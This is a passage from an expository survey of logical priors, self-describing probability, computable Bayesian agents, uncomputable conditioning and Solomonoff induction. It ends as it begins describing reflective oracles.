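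Demski acknowledges a drawback: the probability of a general law, such as "every toss lands heads", need not approach 1 as confirming instances accumulate. Suppose a run that starts from PA happens to keep the sentence "The first tails comes at a toss whose number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1." If PA is consistent, the sentence leads to no contradiction, because PA cannot prove that there is no such number. For each particular toss, PA can prove that neither its number nor any earlier one is such a code, so the sentence implies that the toss lands heads. The run therefore implies heads at every toss anyone could name, but also that some toss lands tails, and no number of observed heads eliminates it.

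Hutter and colleagues' prior uses the Gaifman condition to exclude such runs, but this condition also prevents any program from computing the prior, even in the limit. A designer therefore has to choose between a prior that can confirm every general law and one that is limit computable.

### How the logical prior compares with the Solomonoff mixture

One predictor dominates another if it gives every data string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. The dominant predictor then needs at most a fixed amount of extra evidence to reach the same conclusion. The Solomonoff mixture dominates every computable predictor. Demski conjectured a weaker relation between his own prior and a variant of the mixture whose programs may print their bits in any order, in which each needs at most a constant multiple of the evidence the other needs. He was not confident of a stronger relation,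 because describing a computation in logical sentences may take too many symbols.

A later version of the prior samples programs instead of sentences. Each random program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences. The process keeps the whole list if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise discards it. A short program can print infinitely many sentences, so a regularity that no short axiom expresses can still have a good chance of being drawn.

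At first this modified prior seemed to predict badly. Suppose the data are tosses of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. A program that simulates such a coin has only about a 2⁻⁸⁸¹ chance of matching a typical series of 1,000 tosses, and the process discards it if it gets even one wrong. A program that makes no predictions about the first 1,000 tosses avoids this risk. Its only penalty is for the instruction to wait, which might take 20 bits and so reduce its weight by a factor of about a million. After 1,000 tosses, nearly all the remaining weight would belong to programs making their first prediction, whose accuracy would be untested. This argument was only a sketch, and it left open whether programs that predict only some of the tosses might make the prior predict well.

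According to *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior*, the difficulty was smaller than it had seemed, because the argument lacked a distinction between two ways of taking in evidence. Silent programs have the advantage described above if the agent adds each observed toss to its starting axioms, but not if it conditions on the tosses by Bayes' theorem. When the agent conditions, a silent program leaves the first 1,000 tosses for later programs in the same run to fill in, and the run counts only if those programs fill them in correctly, so silence only postpones the risk of getting them wrong.

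With Bayesian conditioning, the modified prior dominates the Solomonoff mixture, meaning that it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the mixture's probability. This is because one of the programs the prior can draw simulates the mixture and prints the resulting predictions as sentences.

The mixture does not dominate the modified prior in return. Consider the hypothesis that bit n of the data is 1 exactly when the nth sentence of arithmetic is true. A short program can express it by printing, for every sentence, "the bit for this sentence is 1 if and only if" followed by the sentence itself. These statements are consistent with PA, so the modified prior gives the hypothesis a positive probability. The data must then spell out a completion of PA. By a theorem of Antonín Kučera, a program fed with random bits has no chance of printing a completion, so the Solomonoff mixture gives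 this set of sequences probability 0. (Some programs in the mixture stop printing, so its probabilities add up to less than 1 and need a technical extension before they apply to infinite sequences. A commenter on the proof expected the modified prior to dominate the mixture under many reasonable extensions.)

Logic most clearly improves prediction by letting an agent with the modified prior take seriously the possibility that its environment contains a source of mathematical truth that no program could reproduce. It is less clear whether such environments exist, or whether the advantage remains when a real program approximates the prior.

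### A probability that can describe itself

An agent that has beliefs about programs will also need beliefs about its own reasoning, and this self-reference brings back the liar paradox. By Tarski's theorem, a language cannot contain its own truth predicate. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes as a loophole in this theorem. A language can contain a symbol for a probability on its own sentences, provided that the probability describes itself only approximately.

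The ideal would be a probability P that is certain of a statement about its own values exactly when the statement is true. More precisely, for all fractions a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

No coherent P can satisfy this principle. Let L be the sentence "P(L) < 1". If P(L) < 1, then P assigns probability 1 to "P(L) < 1", which is L itself, so P(L) = 1, a contradiction. If P(L) = 1, then P assigns probability 1 to "P(L) < 1", so by the principle P(L) < 1, which is also a contradiction.

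Christiano and his co-authors keep only one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Now P(L) = 1 is possible. In that case, P assigns probability 1 to the false statement that P(L) is less than 1. But for every fraction below 1, it also assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(L) is greater than that fraction, so its error about P(L) is smaller than any positive fraction.

Yudkowsky's example in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* is the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the probability were above 30%, the agent would be certain of that and reject the statement, making the probability 0. If it were below 30%, the agent would be certain of that too, making the probability 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 30%. The agent knows that its probability is between 29.99% and 30.01%, but assigns a 30% chance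 that it is very slightly below 30% and a 70% chance that it is not. In the later theory of logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computable sequence of beliefs that behaves similarly. Its probabilities for such a sentence move back and forth very close to the threshold.

The proof that a suitable P exists pairs each coherent probability with the set of all coherent probabilities that give probability 1 to correct statements of the first one's approximate values. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one probability belongs to its own set. The proof gives no way to find this probability, and no program can compute it because it is coherent.

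*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* reports a proof that such a P also gives all its weight to models with infinitely large "numbers". This is because P assigns probability 1 to the gap between P(L) and 1 being positive, and also to its being smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic every positive gap is larger than 1/n for some n, so here n has to be larger than every ordinary number. A probability that describes itself in this way therefore cannot satisfy the Gaifman condition, and loses the ability to confirm every general law.

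The other drawback is that P cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies its own reflection principle. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains how doing so leads to a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves a related result: even a minimal theory of probability becomes inconsistent if it includes the axiom that when a statement has probability 1, the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. This rules out a theory that includes the axiom, but not a probability function for which the axiom happens to be true.

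### What a logical prior would be for

The most direct use is weighing conjectures. Mathematicians already do this informally, and sometimes with numerical rules. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) mentions the Cohen–Lenstra heuristics, which give probabilities for certain properties of number systems. Demski hoped that his prior would help formalize this kind of reasoning. If the proof of a general statement is too long for the approximation to find, the approximation treats the statement as open, and the statement's probability tends to rise as its instances are verified. He added that this could not be made precise without further assumptions about how the approximation works.

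Bets can test some of these probabilities. Two people could bet on whether there are more than a certain number of twin primes below some large limit, and settle the bet after buying enough computing power to count them.

A logical prior might also help an agent choose actions whose results depend on computations. For example, a machine might pay a reward if a certain program prints 1, and the agent might know the program but have no time to run it. To decide whether to pay for a try, the agent needs a probability that the program will print 1. It faces the same problem when it has to predict other agents that are programs. In a 2015 MIRI report, Soares and Fallenstein write that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty. In comments published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher wrote that systems that handle this uncertainty need not resemble theorem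 provers any more than humans do.

But neither coherence nor the reflection principle is enough to choose actions well. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* constructed a case in which an agent can take a sure 5 or a gamble that pays 10 unless a sentence G is true. G states that its own probability is below 0.1, so it has probability 0.1 and the gamble is worth 9 on average. But if the agent is certain that it will take the 5, then taking the gamble has probability 0, and the theory puts almost no limit on what the agent believes would happen if it gambled. It can believe that G would probably be true in that case, which makes the 5 look better and justifies its initial certainty.

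### Whether an ideal helps if nobody can reach it

The main objection to this approach is that nothing guarantees the accuracy of the early approximations. Convergence in the limit doesn't restrict what a program does at any particular time. A program could give probability 0.99 to every claim about a remote digit of π for its first 10¹⁰⁰ steps, then start Demski's procedure, and still converge to the same prior. So the proof of convergence gives an agent no reason to trust its current probabilities. Philosophers who hold that "ought implies can" go further and deny that an agent should be held to a standard that no program can meet.

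Proponents reply that an ideal gives approximations a target, even if it cannot be computed. Soares and Fallenstein grant that practical applications have come before theory in many fields, but they think an engineer who cannot state the problem a system is meant to solve cannot explain why anyone should expect the system to solve it. The work on the modified prior offers some support for this view. Adding observations as axioms has a fault that would be hard to see in a program's output, and people found it because they could analyse the prior's exact definition.

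The analogy with chess has two weaknesses, however. The tree of a chess game is finite, so a computer can search it completely in simple endgames and compare a shortcut with perfect play. For sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes, nobody can compute the ideal probability to any known accuracy, so no such comparison is possible. Each chess position also has only one perfect result, whereas the priors of Hutter and colleagues and of Demski differ on whether enough black ravens should make an agent nearly certain of the law.

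An ideal prior can also fail to cover the cases that matter most to a limited reasoner, those in which it has not finished calculating. If PA settles a digit of π, every coherent prior gives the correct answer probability 1, so the sensible 1/10 that an agent should have before the calculation can come only from the approximation. *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* conjectures that natural approximations of the modified prior do badly here, because they again reward programs for staying silent, and that it would help to condition on each theorem as PA proves it.

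## The case for allowing agents only computable probabilities

Applying the principle that "ought implies can" requires an account of what agents can do. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild 2026) takes this account from Turing. It keeps standard Bayesianism but assumes that everything the agent does, including assigning probabilities, is Turing computable. The aim is to find out which Bayesian norms such an agent could meet in principle.

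In the preprint of the paper, Lopez-Wild argues that no real agent, whether a person, a laptop or a dog, can compute more than a Turing machine can. So if no Turing machine can meet a norm, no real agent can either. An agent is not irrational for failing to do what it cannot do, so real agents need not meet such a norm, though it doesn't follow that they ought to break it.

The argument concerns general methods rather than single beliefs. An agent that will face only a million questions could in principle store the right answers in a table, and every finite table is computable. But there may be no program that can answer any question correctly.

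No program can compute a coherent probability on the sentences of arithmetic, so by this principle no real agent is obliged to have one. The principle does not determine what agents should believe about arithmetic instead.

Gordon Belot applies a similar test to theories of chance in *That Does Not Compute* (2023). Many philosophers think that, under certain conditions, an agent's degree of belief in an event should equal the event's chance. Belot counts it against a theory if it makes it impossible for computable agents to follow this rule, and he finds that this fault is fairly common.

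### Between ideal and bounded rationality

Lopez-Wild places the programme between the two sides of a recent dispute. On one side, Jennifer Carr defends ideal epistemology, which describes what perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power would believe. A theory for limited agents must specify which limits excuse a mistake. Usually, being unable to memorize a million data points counts as an excuse, but being prone to delusional reasoning or implicit bias does not. Carr argues that only convention separates these cases, and that there is no uniquely correct choice of details such as how much memory to assume. An ideal theory avoids both problems by making no allowance for limits. Carr accepts that, as a result, "ought" no longer implies "can".

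On the other side, David Thorstad defends theories of bounded rationality. He argues that their standards need not rest on convention, because they can be justified in the same ways as those of ideal theories, for example by the value of accurate beliefs or good decisions. He also proposes a principled way to decide which limits matter, counting only those that belong to an agent's cognitive architecture, which stays fixed over time. The capacity of a person's working memory is part of the architecture, but its current contents are not. Thorstad accepts that what is rational then depends on the agent's abilities.

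Lopez-Wild finds Thorstad's replies convincing but wants a theory that applies to everyone. Ideal theory applies to everyone, but it counts all humans as irrational, whether they plan carefully or decide by horoscope. (This complaint is weaker than it looks, because an ideal theory could measure how far each person falls short.) Computability limits all agents. A laptop and a person differ in memory and speed, but no amount of either makes an uncomputable function computable.

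This middle position is hard to defend, however. If inability excuses agents from computing the uncomputable, it should also excuse a person from a calculation that would take a thousand years, which leads back to Thorstad's view. If it does not excuse the person, Carr can ask why uncomputability is different. The argument works better as a way to show that no real agent has to meet certain norms. It does not show that any actual agent can meet the remaining norms, because a computable function can take far too long to compute.

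### Computable beliefs about a data stream

Much of the work on computable Bayesian agents studies agents that observe an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. As before, μ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with the string x. The measure μ is computable if a single program, given any string x and any margin of error, returns a fraction within that margin of μ(x). Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, notes that the values of μ on finite strings also determine the probabilities of more complicated events, such as the share of 1s tending to 1/2.

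For example, suppose a coin lands heads (1) with probability p = 1/√2, or about 0.7071. The string 110 then has probability p²(1 − p), or about 0.1464. No program can write out all the digits of p, but a program can calculate the string's probability to within any margin by using a close enough approximation of p. The three factors are all between 0 and 1, so if the approximation is off by at most 0.0001, the string's probability is off by at most 0.0003. For a string of length n and a margin ε, the program only needs to calculate p to within ε/n.

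If p is not computable, neither is μ, because μ(1) = p. One such p is the number whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't.

An agent with a computable μ can compute its predictions by approximating μ(x1) and μ(x) closely enough and dividing the first by the second, as long as μ(x) is positive. An agent using the Solomonoff mixture cannot compute its predictions, but the mixture dominates every computable predictor, which no computable μ does.

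People rarely think in numbers, so it is not obvious what it would mean for their beliefs to be computable. In *Computable Qualitative Probability*, Lopez-Wild starts from judgments that one event is at least as likely as another. A classical theorem guarantees that exactly one probability measure fits these judgments if they satisfy certain axioms and the agent can divide every event it thinks possible into less likely ones. Lopez-Wild also assumes that a program can list all pairs of simple events in which the agent finds one strictly less likely than the other, and proves that an algorithm can then calculate the measure.

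The algorithm repeatedly divides the possibilities into equally likely halves and measures an event's probability by comparing the event with the resulting parts. Suppose an agent finds rain tomorrow more likely than two heads in a row from a fair coin, but less likely than heads on a single toss. Its probability for rain is then between 1/4 and 1/2, and comparisons with longer series of tosses narrow the range further.

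### Infinite lotteries

The main theorem of *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* is about countable additivity. This property fails in the infinite lottery described earlier, where every ticket has probability 0 but some ticket is certain to win. Philosophers call such a probability merely finitely additive, because it adds up for any two exclusive events but not always for infinitely many. Bruno de Finetti thought an agent should be free to have such beliefs, since countable additivity rules out every fair lottery over the natural numbers. Equal positive probabilities in such a lottery would add up to infinity.

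Lopez-Wild argues that no merely finitely additive probability is computable. Suppose a program receives a set of tickets as an endless list, with one entry for each ticket showing whether it is in the set. The program outputs better and better approximations to the probability that the winning ticket is in the set. If the set contains all the tickets, the program must eventually output a number above 1/2. By then it has read only finitely many entries, say those for tickets 0 to 999. If the set had contained only those tickets, the program would have read the same entries and given the same output, although the correct probability would have been 0. A similar argument applies to every merely finitely additive probability on the sets of natural numbers.

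The preprint states the theorem more generally, for any countably generated algebra of events, and in this form it is false. A counterexample uses the sets of natural numbers whose pattern eventually repeats, such as the even numbers, the multiples of 3, or all numbers except 5 and 17. Each set has a finite description, and combining them with "and", "or" and "not" gives sets of the same kind. The probability of each set is its long-run share of the numbers, which is 1/2 for the even numbers, 1/3 for the multiples of 3 and 0 for any finite set. A program can calculate this share from the description, and the shares of two disjoint sets add up to the share of their union. The result is a computable fair lottery in which every ticket has probability 0 and the set of all tickets has probability 1.

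The proof wrongly assumes that the sets {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on get arbitrarily close to the set of all natural numbers. In the proof's topology, its rule for which sets count as close to each other, the sets that contain all of 1, 2, 3, … and at least one other natural number form a neighbourhood of the full set. The full set is the only such set, so this neighbourhood contains none of the finite sets.

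Whether a fair lottery is computable therefore depends on the form in which the agent receives questions about it. Lopez-Wild's argument holds for questions given as endless lists, but people and computers usually ask questions using finite descriptions. This weakens the step from the theorem to a norm. Lopez-Wild concludes that real agents' beliefs must be countably additive to be coherent, which would make de Finetti's lottery impossible for them. But an agent that works with finite descriptions can have coherent, computable beliefs that treat the lottery as fair.

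The dispute matters less for agents that observe bits and consider only events that finitely many observations settle. For these events, additivity for pairs implies countable additivity, because no such event can be split into infinitely many mutually exclusive, nonempty events of the same kind.

### Which data streams lead to the truth

A theorem Paul Lévy proved in 1937 implies that a Bayesian agent estimating a quantity from more and more data assigns probability 1, in advance, to the set of data streams on which its estimates converge to the true value. The theorem does not identify these streams.

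Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, identify them for computable agents using algorithmic randomness, the theory of what makes a single sequence typical of a random process. One way to test a sequence is to give it a score that rises as a suspicious pattern continues. For a fair coin, the score could be the number of heads before the first tails. This score averages 1 but is infinite for the all-heads sequence 111…, which therefore fails the test. More generally, a Schnorr test is a score that is never negative, that a program can approach from below, and whose average under μ is a computable number. A sequence is Schnorr random relative to μ if its score on every such test is finite.

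An agent can try to estimate the scores themselves. Huttegger and colleagues prove that the agent's estimates of all the scores converge to the true values on exactly the Schnorr random sequences.

The agent in the previous section that treats each raven as a fair coin toss fails if all ravens are black, because it sees 111…, which is not random relative to its prior. Another agent might give probability 1/2 to the fair coin and 1/2 to the law that all ravens are black. After ten black ravens, its probability for the law is 1024/1025, and it keeps rising towards 1. For this agent 111… is random, because the sequence has probability at least 1/2 under its prior, so a score that was infinite on it would have an infinite average.

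A sequence is random in this sense if it is typical under the agent's own probabilities, even if it looks orderly. According to Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, two agents who agree on which sequences are random can be said to expect the same global regularities in the data.

An agent would also like to know how close it is to the truth. Huttegger and colleagues show that for some Schnorr random sequences, a program can calculate how many observations are enough for any required accuracy, which they regard as good news for induction. However, their proof covers only sequences with a special property that the tosses of a fair coin have with probability 0, and they leave the other sequences as an open question. The result is worse if the average score no longer has to be computable. For some computable priors, every sequence that leads to the truth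 about all these quantities lacks a computable rate of convergence for at least one of them.

A related problem is learning a fixed parameter, such as the bias of a coin. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, show that computable agents can learn the Schnorr random parameters if some feature of the data determines the parameter, as the long-run share of heads determines a coin's bias. They also show that some computable parameters are not learnable in this sense.

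Belot objects that convergence theorems make Bayesians overconfident. Suppose an agent wonders whether its data will be all 0s from some point on. The agent is open-minded, so whatever it has seen, some further data would raise its probability for "yes" to at least 1/2 and other data would lower it below 1/2. If both kinds of data keep arriving forever, the agent never settles on an answer.

Typical sequences are like this, in a topological sense of "typical" that does not depend on anyone's prior. A property is typical in this sense if it follows from a list of requirements of a certain kind. For each requirement, any finite string can be extended to a longer one that guarantees the requirement is met, whatever comes after. Yet by Lévy's theorem, the agent gives sequences like this probability 0.

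Some philosophers respond to sceptical arguments by giving up countable additivity, but computable agents could not do so where Lopez-Wild's argument applies. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) instead answer the sceptical arguments with their result about randomness. For computable agents, the sequences that lead to failure have probability 0 and also share a property: each fails a test that a program can help carry out and that the agent, given its prior, expects the sequence to pass.

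This reply explains why the agent ignores the failures, but does not show that the actual data are random relative to its prior. Under a fair-coin prior, for example, no sequence that a deterministic program could print is random. Zaffora Blando finds that whether Belot's objection applies also depends on the question. For several classes of fairly simple questions, success is also topologically typical, but every sufficiently complex class includes questions for which it is not.

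Much therefore depends on the choice of prior, and restricting agents to computable priors can also limit what they learn. In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild uses algorithmic randomness to guide agents who are unsure which prior best represents their beliefs, and proves that a program could in principle carry out the method.

### Computable preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if it assigned each outcome a numerical value, or utility, and preferred the gamble with the highest expected (average) utility. Lopez-Wild's *A computable von Neumann-Morgenstern representation theorem* (2025) gives a version of this result for computable agents.

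A program could find the agent's utilities from its preferences. In a simple case, winning nothing has utility 0 and winning 100 dollars has utility 1. The utility of a certain 40 dollars is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between the 40 dollars and a chance p of winning 100. Suppose the program can eventually confirm every strict preference the agent has. If it finds that the agent prefers the 40 dollars to a 0.5 chance of winning 100, but prefers a 0.6 chance to the 40 dollars, the utility is between 0.5 and 0.6. The program can test many values of p in parallel, so that if one is the exact point of indifference and its test never finishes, the others still narrow the range.

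An agent that can compute expected utilities to any desired accuracy still cannot always identify the best option. Suppose gamble A has an expected utility of 1/2, while B has the same expected utility plus a bonus of 2⁻ᵗ if a certain program halts after t steps. To find out whether B is strictly better, the agent would have to know whether the program halts. But it can always come within any chosen ε > 0 of the maximum expected utility by calculating both expected utilities to within ε/2 and taking the option with the higher estimate.

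### When no program can compute the update

The most serious difficulty for the programme is conditioning, the Bayesian rule for learning. If an observation has positive probability, probabilities conditional on it are simple ratios. But the exact value of a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, usually has probability 0, so the ratio is 0/0 and mathematicians need a more general definition. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) prove in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that these conditional probabilities can be uncomputable even when the joint distribution of the quantities is computable.

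One of their examples begins with a fair coin. If it lands heads, a number X comes from a fixed list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, with probability 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second and so on. If it lands tails, X is a random point between 0 and 1. Given the exact value of X, the coin landed heads with probability 1 if X is a fraction, and tails if it isn't. A program that reads the digits of X one by one can never determine which, because every finite string of digits begins some fractions and some irrational numbers. It can still do well on average by guessing heads whenever X is extremely close to one of the first k fractions on the list, and tails otherwise. As k grows, the probability of a wrong guess tends to 0.

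Another example rules out even this kind of success. It hides the halting problem in a number that is easy to generate:

1. Choose a computer program at random, with probability 4/5 for program 0, 4/25 for program 1, 4/125 for program 2 and so on.
2. Generate the binary digits of a number X one at a time, while running the chosen program step by step.
3. Toss a fair coin for each digit until the program halts. For the digit at that step, choose 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. Then go back to fair tosses forever.

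A computer can follow these instructions, so the joint distribution is computable. Suppose an agent observes X exactly and wants to know the probability that the chosen program was program 0. Compared with a program that never halts, a program that halts makes X 4/3 times as likely if the digit at the halting step is 0, and 2/3 times as likely if it is 1. Bayes' theorem compares program 0 with all the others, so the answer depends on which of them halt. For example, suppose program 0 never halts. Its probability given X is then between 0.78 and 0.82 if program 1 never halts either, and below 0.77 or above 0.83 if program 1 halts. A good approximation of this probability would therefore show whether program 1 halts, a better one would show whether program 2 halts, and so on.

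Ackerman and colleagues prove that no program can compute these probabilities on any set of values of X whose total probability exceeds 5/6. Anyone who knew which programs halt could compute them, so the task is exactly as hard as the halting problem. The probabilities are also uncomputable in a modified version of the example where they vary smoothly with X, so sudden jumps do not explain the result.

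Conditioning is computable in many ordinary cases. One is when a program can tell the possible observations apart and each has positive probability. Another is when the observation has a suitable computable density given each hypothesis, so that Bayes' rule applies directly.

Measurement error can also help. Suppose the agent sees X plus an independent random error with a bounded, computable density. In the example with the fractions, the agent then only has to work out how likely the reading is for each possible value of X, and no longer has to decide whether X is a fraction. Fractions far down the list have tiny prior probabilities, and the bound on the density limits how much a reading can raise them. A program can therefore ignore all but the first few fractions with a small, known loss of accuracy.

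Huttegger and colleagues rely on similar restrictions in their convergence results. They assume that a computable formula gives the agent's conditional expectations, and they acknowledge that this assumption limits where their theorems apply.

Lopez-Wild's principle implies that conditioning cannot be a norm where no program can carry it out, but Lopez-Wild leaves open which rule should replace it. The problem is milder for an agent that receives its data bit by bit. In the halting example, any finite series of digits has positive probability, so a program can compute the probability of program 0 given the first n digits of X. As n grows, these values converge to the probability given all of X, which is therefore limit computable from the digits. However, no program can provide a general bound on how much later digits will change the answer.

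## Can a class of models contain its own best predictor?

An agent that uses only computable probabilities must still choose which hypotheses to consider. The widest natural choice is all computable hypotheses, but no computable predictor can learn every pattern in that class, so the best predictor for the class is outside it. This matters most for an agent surrounded by other agents like itself, because none of its hypotheses would describe them correctly.

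### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam set two conditions for a method that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s. The method should be computable, and if the sequence follows a computable pattern, the method should eventually give the correct next bit a probability above 1/2 and keep doing so. In 1963 he proved that no method meets both conditions. For any computable method, a program can calculate the method's prediction at each step and print the bit with the lower probability, which produces a computable sequence that the method fails to predict.

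Laplace's rule is a simple method to try this on. After n bits, k of which were 1s, the probability it gives that the next bit is a 1 is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the program prints 1 when there is a tie.

| Bits so far | Rule's probability of a 1 | Bit the program prints | Rule's probability of that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
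| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The result is 101010…, a trivial pattern. Laplace's rule never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, because it depends on the number of 1s but not on their order.

Adding the missing pattern to the method does not solve the problem. Suppose a new method gives weight 1/2 to Laplace's rule and 1/2 to the hypothesis that the sequence is 101010…. It assigns probability 3/4 to the first bit being 1, so the program prints 0. That refutes the added hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule. The program goes on to print 01101010…, which is just as easy to describe, and the new method never learns it.

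The argument also works if the program can only approximate the method's probabilities, and so cannot always recognize a tie. The program can approximate the probability of a 1 to within 0.01, then print 0 if the approximation is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The method then never gives the correct bit a probability above 0.51.

Carnap replied that he would consider only laws in which each bit depends on a fixed number of bits just before it. He thought no physicist would take seriously a law about, say, the prime-numbered positions. Laplace's rule still fails under this restriction, since it can't learn 101010…, where each bit depends only on the one before. But a computable method can learn all the deterministic laws Carnap had in mind, because a program can list them. The sequence that defeats such a method follows a law of some other kind, so Putnam's argument is decisive only against methods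 meant to learn every computable pattern.

Putnam thought scientists do better than any fixed formula. They accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data and move on to the next when it fails, so they eventually settle on any true computable hypothesis that somebody proposes. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and others, objects that this procedure relies on an outside source of hypotheses. No program can supply all the computable ones, and a Bayesian could use the same source.

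However, according to de Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, several existing proposals for adding hypotheses to a Bayesian's list along the way can fail to converge on a true hypothesis even after someone has proposed it. If new hypotheses keep arriving, each tailored to the data already seen, and they get credit for fitting those data, they can keep outweighing the true one. The remedy is to treat each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the agent did.

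### Averaging over every computable hypothesis

It is easy to define a predictor that learns every computable pattern if the predictor itself does not have to be computable. There are only as many computable measures as there are programs, so one can number them μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. Give each a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and let

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

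ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ μᵢ(x).

This is dominance, and it limits how badly ξ can do. Suppose a predictor pays a penalty of log₂(1/q) bits whenever it gives probability q to the bit that occurs. Its total penalty on a string x is then the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave to x. Taking logarithms in the inequality shows that

penalty of ξ ≤ penalty of μᵢ + log₂(1/wᵢ).

For example, if the hypothesis "101010…" has weight 1/1024, the total penalty of ξ on that sequence is at most 10 bits, because the hypothesis has no penalty there. Giving the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less adds at least one bit to the penalty, so ξ can do this at most ten times, while Laplace's rule does it at every step. Since the total penalty is finite, the probability ξ gives the correct bit tends to 1. If the data come from a random computable source, ξ's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability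 1.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) distinguishes two ways to understand this success. The first is that ξ is reliable in any computable environment. This is reassuring only if the environment is computable, and the statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature does not seem to be bound by the same computability restrictions as statisticians. The second treats the μᵢ as rival predictors rather than as theories about the world. The penalty bound holds for every string, whatever produced it, so ξ does almost as well as any computable rival even in an uncomputable environment, but on this view ξ is not itself one of the possible methods.

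No program can list the computable measures and nothing else. Suppose one could, and ξ gave the measures on its list the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The program could then calculate ξ(x) to within 2⁻ⁿ from the first n terms, because the remaining weights add up to 2⁻ⁿ. So ξ would be computable and would learn every computable pattern, which Putnam's argument rules out. A program can list all programs, but it has no general way to remove those that sometimes run forever without giving an answer.

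### The Solomonoff mixture

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous, keeps the faulty programs in the list. For a program that receives an endless supply of fair coin tosses and prints bits as it goes, let ν(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. If the program can get stuck, ν(x0) + ν(x1) can be less than ν(x). For example, a program might print a 0 and then toss a coin, printing 0s forever after heads and nothing more after tails. Then ν(0) = 1, but ν(00) = 1/2 and ν(01) = 0. A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. The semimeasures that programs produce in this way are exactly the lower semicomputable ones.

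The Solomonoff mixture is the weighted sum

M(x) = 2^(−ℓ₁) ν₁(x) + 2^(−ℓ₂) ν₂(x) + …

where ℓᵢ is the length of program i in bits, in a code chosen so that the weights add up to at most 1. As before, M(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓᵢ) νᵢ(x), so the total penalty of M exceeds that of a hypothesis with a 100-bit program by at most 100 bits.

M is lower semicomputable, as the first section explained, so the widened class contains a member that dominates every member. A simpler case shows why the diagonal argument no longer applies. Suppose a list contains every program that takes a number as input, and let fₙ(n) be the output of program n on input n. If every program finished on every input, the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would differ from every function on the list. But some programs never finish, and if program n calculates g, it never finishes on input n, so there is no contradiction.

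Many people think the preference for short programs justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple theories. Sterkenburg doubts this because the guarantee comes from dominance alone. The same mixtures can also be written without mentioning program length, and different programming languages give different mixtures, which can disagree widely on any particular string.

However, Leike and Hutter showed that the predictions M(x1)/M(x) are only limit computable. Putnam's argument shows why no program can approach them all from below. If one could, another program could search for a number t such that, after t 1s, the mixture gives a further 1 a probability above 1/2. It would find one, because the mixture learns the pattern 111…. It would then print t 1s and a 0, search in the same way for how many 1s to print next, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence is computable, so the mixture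 should learn it. But the mixture gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 just before every 0, so it doesn't learn the sequence.

Even if we count every limit computable predictor as a possible learning method, this class has no best member either, because for each such predictor there is a limit computable sequence that it never learns. Sterkenburg extends this result to every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, the standard ranking of uncomputable quantities, and concludes that a universal learning machine is impossible.

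Anyone who uses a limit computable method must decide when to stop calculating and act on the current approximation. If a program makes this decision, the resulting predictor is computable and misses some computable pattern.

### Why a stronger computer does not help

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. For example, a halting oracle determines whether any given ordinary program will stop. A computer with this oracle can calculate the predictions of the Solomonoff mixture to any accuracy.

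But the halting oracle also makes new patterns possible, because a program that uses it can calculate the mixture's predictions and print the less likely bit each time. To learn such patterns, an agent needs a mixture over all programs that use the halting oracle. Computing that mixture's predictions requires a stronger oracle, which leads to the same problem. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that this happens with every oracle whose answers are fixed.

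### Reflective oracles

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced an oracle in 2015 that answers questions about programs that can toss coins and call the oracle itself. Given such a program T, a string x and a fraction p, the oracle returns yes if T prints a 1 on input x with probability above p, and no if that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

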